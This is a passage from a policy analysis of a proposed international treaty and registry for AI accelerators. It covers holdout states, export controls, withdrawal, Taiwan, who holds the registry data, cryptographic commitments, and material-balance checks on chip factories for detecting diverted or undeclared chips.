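A treaty binds only the states that join it. Suppose every country but one has joined. A dealer in the remaining country, the holdout, orders accelerators from a member state, and the registry records the sale. After delivery, nobody in the holdout has to report where the chips go next, and inspectors have no right to look for them. The dealer can resell them to a secret buyer abroad without breaking local law and without the government's involvement or knowledge.

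Today's export controls have the same weakness, with Malaysia and Singapore as the alleged transit points. Smugglers can now choose among roughly 150 countries where most chips arrive without a licence. If only one state stayed outside the treaty, smugglers could again route chips through it, but its imports would soon look too large for its economy. How much of the smuggling resumed would depend on how many chips treaty members were willing to sell to that state.

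### Four kinds of holdout

A chip producer outside the treaty could do the most damage, because it could supply secret buyers without importing finished chips. Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Under an agreement without China, China would be a holdout with its own chip industry, and the treaty would look much like today's export controls with better records.

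A large buyer makes few or no chips but can plausibly order hundreds of thousands, so a few thousand re-exports would be hard to notice. A small transit state has little use for accelerators, so big orders would stand out, and its brokers would do better with cargo supposedly bound for another country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by requiring the sending and receiving members to agree on a route with the technical body, and that route could avoid the holdout's ports.

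The fourth kind is a member that buys chips openly for years and then withdraws. The register lists its chips on the day it leaves, but the entries go out of date from then on.

| Holdout | What members can withhold | How soon that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip producer | Manufacturing equipment and memory | Slowly, because existing factories keep running |
| Large buyer | New chips | Within a year or two, as its chips fall behind |
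| Small transit state | Chips beyond its own needs | At once for direct sales, but hardly at all for cargo in transit |
| Member that withdraws | Replacements and newer models | Slowly, because it already has working chips |

### Export controls at the treaty's border

In the draft, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval. Sales to non-members have a presumption of denial, which is slightly short of a ban, but exceptions would presumably be rare because Article I allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

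The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter. Even a sale between members needs the consent of both the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. A version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for a halt to superintelligence, gives the reasons. An accelerator is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for many. The drafters also especially fear that a country will join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

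The draft also requires non-members to get authorisation for ordinary advanced chips, defined as any made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That would include the processors in most phones and many cars. Belfield would restrict only large quantities of leading AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips. The draft's broader rule would put far more pressure on a holdout, but it would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI and give the treaty's customs officers much more to check.

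A registry still needs export controls if any state stays outside it. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this for their own proposed supply registry. It would not control exports itself, but governments could use its data to refuse licences to suspicious exporters and to coordinate trade restrictions.

American rules today restrict a list of countries and leave most of the world open, whereas the treaty would restrict every country except its members. Each member would police its own ports to meet its own treaty obligation, so Malaysian customs officers would no longer be enforcing American policy. The treaty would cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. If China joined, the Chinese companies that allegedly bought smuggled servers could order them openly.

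The border would still be only as effective as the weakest member's customs service, because a broker could declare chips in a member state with poor inspections and then smuggle them into the holdout. In the equation for illicit supply, those chips count as diverted declared stock. To avoid counting them twice, the holdout term should include only chips that members lawfully sold to the holdout.

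### A holdout that buys 1% of world output

Suppose chipmakers produce 20 million H100e a year. That is a round number for the example, about the size of the world's whole stock at the end of 2025, and current output may well be higher. If a holdout lawfully receives 1% of it, 200,000 H100e leave the register every year. The leak is then:

yearly leak = world output × holdout's share × share re-exported

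| Share re-exported | Leak per year | Leak over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e |
| 50% | 100,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e |
| 90% | 180,000 H100e | 540,000 H100e |

If this one country re-exported half its chips, it would supply about a fifth of the total that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2025. Nobody knows what share it would re-export. Megaspeed's share would be 37% if the whole gap in its chip counts were due to diversion, which nobody has shown. A dealer in a country outside the treaty might re-export more, because local law would not forbid it.

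Members have more control over the holdout's share of chips than over its re-exports. If they approved only one sale in twenty, the holdout would receive 10,000 H100e a year, and if half of those were re-exported, the leak would fall to 5,000. A strict rule on sales would therefore reduce the leak more than any plausible effort to police re-exports from outside.

Members that wanted to keep selling to a holdout could at least check whether it had enough electricity to run the chips it bought. Running 200,000 H100s would take about 200 megawatts, and running the same capacity in B200s would take about 110. If a holdout bought 200,000 H100e but its data centres could draw only 40 megawatts, it could run at most about 72,000 H100e, even with B200s. The other 128,000 would have to be in storage or abroad. This check relies on satellite images and energy data, so it would work even if the holdout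 refused all inspections. A holdout with enough power could still re-export chips and leave its data centres half empty.

### Why a state would join, and why it might not

Access to chips is the main reward for joining the treaty. A large buyer that makes no accelerators would have to join or let its data centres fall behind. Belfield argues that this pressure lasts because states can't usefully stockpile chips that become outdated within months or years. He also expects members to refuse to sell to a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI companies by ignoring the safety rules. Chip producers would feel less pressure to join, as would transit states with little use for chips of their own.

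Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit, but none of the fifteen articles in their draft contains a promise to defend a member. The draft does allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, in member and non-member states alike, as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence. That threat might frighten a government with such a project, but it is a poor response to a country whose dealers merely resell chips. Trade sanctions or visa bans seem more proportionate in that case.

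Transit profits are probably a weaker reason to stay out of the treaty than they first appear. At the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, re-exports of 100,000 H100e a year would be worth about $3.1 billion. If local brokers kept 10%, they would earn about $310 million a year, and the government would receive only part of that. This might attract a small, poor state, but a rich trading centre would risk losing far more in legitimate technology business.

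Sovereignty is a more serious objection. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, while the other members could only make recommendations. Belfield acknowledges that his own proposal could be criticized, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. He expects that large importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent it.

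A government would also need to trust the founders to keep supplying it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, describes recent American chip policy as inconsistent and advises other countries to be careful about relying on AI technology they do not control. A treaty could be more stable than a licensing policy, but the draft's presumption of approval is not a guarantee. A cautious state might both join the treaty and fund a domestic chip industry.

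The most important state to stay outside the treaty could be one of its expected founders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the incentive to sign may depend heavily on that gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join as a game in which each side compares an equal agreement, assigned a value of 1, with continuing to race. Even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might do better to join, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

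A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the value of victory, so the leader should join unless victory is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as an equal agreement. If the leader puts the risk of catastrophe at only 5%, the threshold falls to about 1.3. The weaker side could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

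These calculations concern agreements that limit AI development. A registry alone would require less of the United States, but if China joined on the draft's terms, Washington would have to give up most of its power to deny China chips. An American government that cares mainly about its lead could stay out for that reason alone.

### What trade restrictions did for earlier treaties

Treaties often limit trade with non-members. According to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, the most common clauses on non-members require members to encourage them to join and to restrict trade with them unless they meet the treaty's requirements.

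The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Members may not send non-members any Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no peaceful uses. Since 2000, they also may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, including thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals have large industrial uses, and members may export them to a non-member only if its government certifies the end use.

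The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, but its trade rules only partly explain why so many states joined. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they stood to lose export sales. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and Syria joined only under threat of air strikes. Trade restrictions seem to work much better on states with a commercial interest in membership than on states that stay out for military reasons.

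The Montreal Protocol is a better test, since CFCs were ordinary commercial goods. Its original trade clause, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, gave members one year to ban CFC imports from non-members and three years to list products containing CFCs, which most members would then ban too. UNEP's amended text shows that members extended the import ban to each new group of chemicals the treaty came to cover. A chip treaty would similarly have to update its list as new designs appeared.

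South Korea, a major exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of its decision commonly give the trade clause as one reason. But China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich members had created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, so the clause's effect is hard to separate from the fund's. According to Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, some negotiators saw maximum participation as the clause's main aim, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to non-members.

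Both treaties suggest that restricting trade would bring in most large buyers of chips, especially if poorer states also received help with the cost of inspections. The draft's trade clause stops members from selling AI chips to a holdout, but unlike the Montreal Protocol, it does not ban imports. Members could therefore still buy chips from a producer outside the treaty, and those purchases would help the producer pay for its factories.

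### Leaving with the chips

Most arms-control treaties let members leave if they give notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the draft treaty requires 12 months. During those months, the departing state would have to send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to places the council controls, or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond the precedents they could readily find.

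A government determined to leave might ignore all of this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in 2003 North Korea claimed that one day was enough, because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed didn't stop its programme.

The drafters suggest three stronger measures without adopting them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working, or members could keep important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. All three would make withdrawal less useful but joining harder to accept, since a rival could switch off a member's computing during an unrelated dispute.

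Without such measures, members would have to wait for the departing state's chips to age. Waiting would help somewhat against a state that had only bought chips, but much less against one that had built its own factories. This difference justifies the stricter rule on equipment, despite the diplomatic strain it causes.

### Taiwan: essential but unable to join as a state

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China, which claims it as a province, would object to its signing the treaty as a state. If the draft treated Taiwan as an ordinary non-member, the results would be absurd. TSMC would face a presumption of denial whenever it ordered new equipment, and Taiwan would have no duty to report the chips it made.

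Scher and colleagues propose following the nuclear precedent for Taiwan. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. The arrangement has lasted since the early 1970s, but it also relied on American pressure, which ended secret nuclear weapons work in Taiwan in 1988. The Montreal Protocol is another useful model. According to Brack, it exempted from its trade restrictions any non-member that submitted data and that the members found to be following the rules. A similar clause would allow chip trade with Taiwan without settling whether it is a state.

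The rule on equipment would remain a problem even then. If members treated Taiwan as a member, each sale of chip-making machines to TSMC would need the council's consensus, so China could block it. Taiwan would hardly accept a Chinese veto over its most important industry. The treaty could approve replacement equipment for existing factories in advance and reserve the veto for expansion, but China might then demand the same for its own factories.

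### Renting registered chips from a holdout

The draft treaty allows companies in states outside the treaty to rent chips over the internet from data centres in member states, so they don't need to import them. The chips would stay at their registered address, where inspectors could check that nobody used them for prohibited training. The drafters say members could also ban non-members from renting chips, or even from using AI models online.

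Allowing rentals would reduce demand for smuggled chips, and members could cut off a customer at once but can't recall a chip they have shipped. But rentals would also weaken the main reward for joining, since a state could get most of the computing it wanted without accepting inspections. A reasonable compromise would be to allow small rentals and reserve large ones for members, much as the American rule of November 2026 sets a threshold for restricted companies.

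Such a limit would require records of users as well as owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that large cloud companies verify the identity of big customers, ask what their AI projects are for, and refuse anyone they cannot verify. Banks already run similar checks to prevent money laundering, with mixed results. In 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for systemic failures in these checks. A customer in a holdout state could also rent through several front companies in member states, as smugglers have used fronts to buy servers.

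A company in a member state could also rent unregistered chips in a holdout without bringing any hardware home. The draft bars members from letting companies in their jurisdiction carry out prohibited training, wherever the chips are, but inspectors could not see what chips in the holdout were doing. The register would not show the rental either, so members would have to ban such rentals and look for payments to the holdout's data centres.

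## Institutional precedents: who holds the registry data

Inspectors look for diversion by comparing chips with registry entries, so anyone who can rewrite the entries can hide a diversion. A treaty has to settle who keeps the registry, who can change it and who can read it. Each state could keep its own registry and send summaries abroad, one international body could hold all the records, or several parties could hold matching copies.

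### One false entry under three arrangements

Suppose a government secretly takes 200 accelerators from a commercial data centre in March and sends them to a military laboratory. In June it hears that inspectors are coming. The register lists 1,000 chips at the site but only 800 remain, so the government wants a new entry saying that the operator shredded the other 200 in March.

National registries make this easy. The operator files a certificate of destruction, an official signs as witness, and the registrar enters it under the March date. Other states receive only a total, which falls from, say, 400,000 chips to 399,800. Employees of the operator or the registrar might notice, but to report it they would have to inform on their own government.

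With a single international registry, a government that wanted to falsify an entry would need an international inspector to sign a false certificate or a secretariat official to alter the record. Colleagues might notice that no inspector had travelled to the site on the recorded date. But if the secretariat held the only copy of the registry, an insider or hacker who altered both the entry and the logs would leave nothing to check the entry against.

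With matched copies, the host government, an international body and a rival government would each receive every entry as soon as the operator filed it, so both outside holders could see if an entry dated March had arrived in June. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for recording the data traffic inside a data centre. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party would each supply a recording system, and any mismatch would alert all three.

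Copies would not help if the government had filed the false certificate in March, because every holder would have the same false entry. But the government would have needed a cover story and a willing witness before knowing whether inspectors would ever visit.

Baker describes two rules that would make such stories less useful. One would require data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, so that an operator couldn't explain a missing chip by claiming it had left the day before. The other would keep chips due for destruction in storage until they were too old to be worth diverting.

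### Host-state capture

The government in this example controls the registrar, the operator and access to the data centre. Such host-state capture defeats most of the checks that work against private smugglers. Buyer and seller can both report a false sale if they answer to the same government. Officials can delay an inspector's visa for a week while the registrar alters the records.

Putting foreign guards at a site helps only a little. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize a facility by force, and that it can limit which people and equipment reach the site even if it leaves the guards alone. They conclude that any verification scheme must account for the possibility that the host withdraws from the agreement.

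If each country kept its own chip registry, the US government would hold the largest one, because American companies own most of the world's computing capacity. Other countries would have to trust it, which is at least as serious a problem as Americans having to trust China's.

An international secretariat is harder to capture, but its host country and large contributors still have influence over it. The host can refuse visas, as the United States did in 1988 when Yasser Arafat wanted to address the United Nations in New York. The General Assembly moved the session to Geneva. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), led a successful campaign to dismiss the organisation's director-general, José Bustani. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

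Staff can have divided loyalties too, especially experts on loan from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

Harack and colleagues suggest placing sensitive verification computers in several neutral countries, so that no single host could demand concessions by threatening to shut them down. This would cost a registry little, because its records would fit on a few servers, but it would not protect the secretariat's budget or staff.

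### How existing inspectorates divide custody

Under comprehensive safeguards, each government runs a national accounting system that collects its nuclear plants' accounts, and reports to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of any month in which a plant's stock changed. The reports cover individual accounting areas, so inspectors can compare them with the operator's books. Other members generally see the agency's conclusions but not the underlying accounts.

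Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, takes national governments out of much of this chain. Companies report directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and can put an offending company under outside administration for up to four months or withdraw its nuclear material. The IAEA also inspects. This arrangement is probably the best existing protection against a government that wants to alter its own records, but it depends on members having given the Commission power over their companies, and the United States and China are unlikely to give a similar body that power.

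The Brazilian-Argentine agency, ABACC, is a more realistic model for two rivals. The two countries founded it in 1991, after years of suspecting each other's nuclear programmes. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Each side has a motive to be thorough, and the IAEA inspects as well in case the two governments decide to overlook each other's violations.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came closest to matched copies. Every six months each side gave the other a database of its missiles and bombers, with a unique identifier for each, and reported changes in between. Inspectors checked a selection on site. The arrangement needed no secretariat, but that left nobody to keep it going when relations collapsed. Baker notes that the two governments stopped inspections during the Covid pandemic, whereas the IAEA continued its own.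 Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the data exchange ended that year, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Each side still has its old copy of the other's data, which becomes less useful every year.

The OPCW's rules deal more with secrecy. Members mark the information they submit as restricted, protected or highly protected, and the secretariat must, where possible, store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant. A special commission handles disputes over leaks. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention also entitles members to see one another's declarations so that they can judge compliance. A chip treaty that copied these rules would keep the register from the public but not from rival governments.

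### A register as a target list

A rival with access to a complete register would know where to send spies or missiles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Companies would also have reason to object, because a competitor who saw 50,000 new chips arriving at one address could guess the size of the next model and roughly when training would start.

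Baker considers such worries manageable because nearly all states have disclosed their civilian nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But both superpowers could retaliate against an attack. Iran could do much less after it was bombed in 2025, and a small state with a military data centre would be in a similar position.

A secretariat that held one central register of the world's AI chips would also be a target for hackers, and would attract at least as much effort as the OPCW has. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside the organization's headquarters.

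Inspectors can sometimes verify what they need to without seeing sensitive information. In 2004 Brazil hid its enrichment centrifuges behind panels, and after some argument the IAEA accepted an arrangement that still let it account for the uranium. Chip inspectors could similarly count and identify accelerators without seeing what they were computing. The chips' location is harder to keep secret because inspectors have to visit it.

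### Fixing a declaration without revealing it

Cryptography lets a state withhold each site's address until that site is inspected. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for North Korea, which had reason to fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would become an American target list if talks failed.

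The scheme uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single letter of the text changes the string completely. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text or find two texts that give the same string.

Take a state with four data centres, A to D. It writes one line for each, such as "Site C, 900 chips", and adds a long random number. It hashes the four lines to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then combines them:

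left = H(*a*, *b*)

right = H(*c*, *d*)

root = H(left, right)

When the treaty begins, the state hands over only the root, its cryptographic commitment to all four lines. A year later, inspectors choose site C. The state shows them the full line for C, together with *d* and "left". The inspectors hash the line to get *c*, combine *c* with *d* to get "right", combine "left" with "right", and check that the result equals the root. They learn nothing about the other three sites. If the state had changed 900 to 700 in the meantime, the result would not match the root.

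The random numbers stop an inspector who has received *d* from discovering site D's line by hashing every plausible version until one matches. The method works for long lists, since proving one entry among a thousand takes only ten hashes.

For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues gave each of the 151,200 points on a map grid its own place in the structure, even if nothing was there. Each point stood for an area roughly a mile across. If American intelligence suspected a point, North Korea could show whether it had declared a site there without revealing anything about the rest. An undeclared site would then face a special inspection.

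That design assumes a freeze, in which the state moves nothing between sites, but data centres replace and move chips all the time. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a version that allows movement. The American and Russian governments would each keep a database of their own warheads. Whenever one of them moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead, it would send the other a commitment to the new entry, which would include the hash of the previous one. It could not later change an earlier entry without breaking the chain of hashes. At agreed intervals, the other side could pick commitments and ask to see particular fields, such as the location.

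Each update would also carry a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing the entry. In Perry's tests, one update took a rented server about 37 minutes to compute. A registry of 20 million chips, with one event per chip each year, would require about 1,400 such servers running continuously. This is affordable, and a different hash function would make it far cheaper.

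Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry would therefore hash everything twice, once with an American standard and once with a Russian one, so that a forger would have to break both. The same approach could work for the United States and China, which has its own hash standard. It protects less well against leaks than against forgery, because either function could expose an entry by revealing its input.

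None of this proves that an entry was true when it was written. If site C held 1,100 chips when the state wrote 900, the commitment preserves the false number. A state could also leave a site off the list. A zero-knowledge proof would expose a record of a chip crossing an ocean in five minutes, but any false entry that obeyed the rules would pass. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to establish whether the entries are correct and the list is complete.

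Perry argues that the national databases are likely to be accurate, because a government that loses track of a warhead risks theft or terrorism, and because foreign surveillance might expose falsified records. This argument is reasonable for warheads but weaker for chips, because a government that keeps a second, secret list of 200 servers runs no comparable danger.

Commitments provide much of the benefit of matched copies without giving rivals a readable list. In the earlier example, the government could not add a March certificate to its records unnoticed in June, because other states would already hold the commitment to its March entries.

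### The case for national and for international custody

The disagreement over custody largely reflects states' differing interests. Harack and colleagues expect states under inspection to prefer a domestic agency as intermediary, to protect their most valuable secrets, while inspecting states will want direct access to get more reliable information. They take no position on whether a treaty needs an international institution, but they think one is most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly leaves open whether reports of large training runs would go to the host government or to an international body.

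Belfield argues on practical grounds for starting with national and allied institutions. A basic registry would need reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), and an international agency could later monitor each country's domestic rules. Starting this way would be quick, but only the United States and its allies would have data on everyone's chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead gives the register to an international technical body. Baker describes, as an illustration rather than a recommendation, a system in which states report their chips and chipmaking machines to an international organisation.

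National custody is probably good enough for ordinary smuggling. A government that wants to catch a dishonest reseller has every reason to keep accurate records, and inspectors can use them. National custody is a poor choice when the government itself is diverting chips. The best compromise would leave the readable entries with national agencies but require them to send cryptographic commitments to an international body and to rival governments whenever an entry changes. International inspectors would then choose which entries to open. This still depends on physical access, because a state could open every entry inspectors asked for but prevent them from checking those entries against the actual chips.

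## Production data: chips made but never declared

Cryptographic commitments protect a registry entry only after somebody has made it. If a factory never declares a chip, there is no entry to falsify, and inspectors at data centres won't notice that the chip is missing. Proponents of a registry concede that undeclared production is one of two sources of illicit chips, so a treaty has to include checks on what factories report.

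### Three ways to make an unrecorded chip

Baker describes three ways chips could be made without being declared, and a hypothetical system for monitoring each. In the simplest, a declared factory lists its machines accurately but understates their output. Baker would meter the machines or their power supply, compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared output, and monitor its exits continuously.

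Factory exits are hard to police because dies are so small. An H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 6,000 of them would fit in a suitcase. By contrast, Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry one as it left a former missile plant. Meters are harder to evade, but a meter that only counts wafers cannot tell an AI chip from a phone processor. Inspectors would also need to check the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry each chip's design, and factory owners guard such details closely. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

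A declared factory could also run undeclared machines. Baker proposes searching for them, comparing the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and monitoring equipment suppliers' sales. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum possible output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

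That cap would be very loose. The most advanced lithography machines expose roughly 160 wafers an hour, and an advanced wafer passes through about 14 times, so one machine running nonstop could process 100,000 wafers a year, enough for more than four million H100 dies. Counting the machines therefore won't reveal a factory that hides 1% of its output, but a single undeclared machine would matter. Such a machine is about as big as a bus and needs many other machines around it for etching, coating and cleaning.

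The third route is a secret factory. Baker would look for its construction using satellites and other intelligence, monitor suppliers' sales, and use challenge inspections to settle suspicions. This works badly if the suppliers answer to the cheating government, or if that government can block the inspection, as China and the United States could under the draft treaty.

Baker judges that meters, searches for hidden machines, later inspections of the chips and a waiting period before their destruction could together give at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempt. He bases this on how similar methods have performed in nuclear arms control, but the methods he proposes have no track record in chip factories.

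### A short list of suppliers

Chip production is concentrated enough for inspectors to know where to start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it has sold only a few hundred of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They add that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

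| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV machines | Mostly imported machines of an older type |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, without EUV |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Amkor expanding | JCET and SJ Semiconductor |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, in small quantities |

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei e Cambricon alzano i prezzi*. Allowing for rounding, these three companies make up the whole market. TSMC's CoWoS is the leading packaging method. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains, it places dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than conventional packaging can provide.

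In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast that world capacity for CoWoS and similar methods would reach 1.3 million wafers in 2026, 28% of it for the similar methods, and that shortages were unlikely. But in April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had persisted and spread to equipment and packaging materials. A shortage helps inspectors somewhat, because customers are waiting for every package and will ask about unexplained losses.

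Counting packaging and memory is also a better way to find undeclared AI chips than counting wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies. Most advanced wafers become phone processors and other ordinary chips, so a factory could hide a few AI wafers among them. A CoWoS line that used more HBM than its declared accelerators needed would be much harder to explain.

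### A material balance for 10,000 wafers

A material balance compares what goes into a factory with what comes out. For accelerators, inspectors would follow wafers into the factory, count the dies cut from them, separate working dies from failures, and match the working dies and HBM stacks with finished chips.

For the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, a standard approximation divides the area of a 300-millimetre wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

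candidates = π × 150² / 814 − π × 300 / √(2 × 814) ≈ 87 − 23, or about 63

The yield is the share of candidate dies that work. TSMC doesn't publish yields for individual products, but in 2020 it reported roughly 0.1 defects per square centimetre for its five-nanometre process. If defects fall at random, the share of H100-sized dies (8.14 square centimetres) with no defect is e^(−0.1 × 8.14), or 44%. The usable yield is well above that because the H100 needs only 132 of the 144 computing blocks on its die, so Nvidia can sell chips with damaged blocks switched off.

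Suppose the true yield is 75% and the factory reports 74%. The table excludes packaging losses and uses the H100's five working HBM stacks.

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidate dies | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Working dies | 472,500 | 466,200 |
| Failed dies | 157,500 | 163,800 |
| HBM stacks needed | 2,362,500 | 2,331,000 |

The factory has hidden 6,300 dies. Nobody could spot this from the yield alone, because yields vary between wafers and change as engineers adjust the process. In the calculation above, raising the defect density from 0.100 to 0.103 would lower the share of perfect dies by one percentage point.

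If chipmakers across the industry produced 20 million H100e a year at a true yield of 75%, understating that yield by one percentage point would hide about 267,000 H100e a year. That is more than half the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2025.

Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem. In 2003, Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of about 200 kilograms of plutonium over 25 years, which officials attributed largely to measurement errors and losses in waste. Dies are easier to account for because inspectors can count them one by one, but inspectors still need to establish whether the dies reported as failures really failed.

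Inspectors could require the factory to keep failed dies until they had retested a sample. If the 6,300 working dies were still in the pile, they would make up 3.8% of it, and testing 80 dies at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. If the factory had already removed them, the pile would be 6,300 dies short, unless somebody had replaced them with convincing scrap. A few working dies in the pile could be honest testing errors, so inspectors would need to agree in advance on how many to allow.

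### Records from different companies

A hidden die is of little use for AI until somebody packages it with memory. If the memory makers report their deliveries honestly, the packaging plant can hide only as many chips as its claimed losses allow:

hidden chips ≤ the smallest of (dies written off, HBM stacks written off ÷ 5, interposers written off)

Suppose the memory makers in the example delivered 2,381,000 stacks. The packaging plant put 2,331,000 into declared chips and wrote off the other 50,000 as damaged. Those 50,000 stacks could complete at most 10,000 hidden H100s, assuming the plant had no other source of memory. Without the memory makers' records, the limit would be 163,800 hidden H100s, one for each die the factory reported as a failure.

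The 6,300 hidden chips still fit within the lower limit, because they need only 31,500 stacks. To catch them, inspectors would have to ask to see the damaged memory. The plant could show them only 18,500 of the 50,000 stacks it had written off, because the rest went into the hidden chips. Matching the records thus narrows the range of possible hidden production, and a physical count of the scrap would reveal the missing stacks.

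Commercial interests also discourage undeclared production. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so a foundry that hides working dies from its customer is keeping goods the customer has paid for. For an H100, the main records are held by TSMC in Taiwan, Nvidia in the United States and memory makers mostly in South Korea. A conspiracy to hide chips would need people in several of these companies, and probably in several countries.

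Epoch AI already does a rough public version of this balance. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported capacity, and HBM from suppliers' disclosures and market-share estimates. It then compares these with chip sales, allowing for the months between making a component and shipping the chip. The comparison could reveal a large gap but not 6,300 missing chips. One wafer supplies interposers for roughly 30 H100s, so those chips would need about 210 of the 1.3 million wafers in the DIGITIMES forecast. Inspectors would need the companies' own records to find a gap that small.

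### China's own supply chain

Comparing companies' records loses most of its value if one government controls all the companies. China comes closest to this, with Huawei designing accelerators, SMIC making the dies, and other domestic companies offering packaging and trying to supply memory. A state with its own supply chain also depends least on smuggling. If a treaty let China buy foreign chips openly but required them to be recorded, its own factories would be the obvious source of secret chips.

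So far that supply chain is small. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a target of about 750,000 Huawei Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. By Huawei's published specifications, each has about half the computing power of an H100, so the target equals roughly 380,000 H100e. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the American H200 policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators it was expected to make that year.

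SMIC wants to raise its output of seven- and five-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. This seems inconsistent with the forecast that Huawei's share will shrink, because if Huawei's output also grew fivefold, Nvidia's would have to grow about twelvefold for the forecast to hold. More likely, poor yields and scarce memory will keep the number of finished chips well below what the wafers would allow, or SMIC will miss its target.

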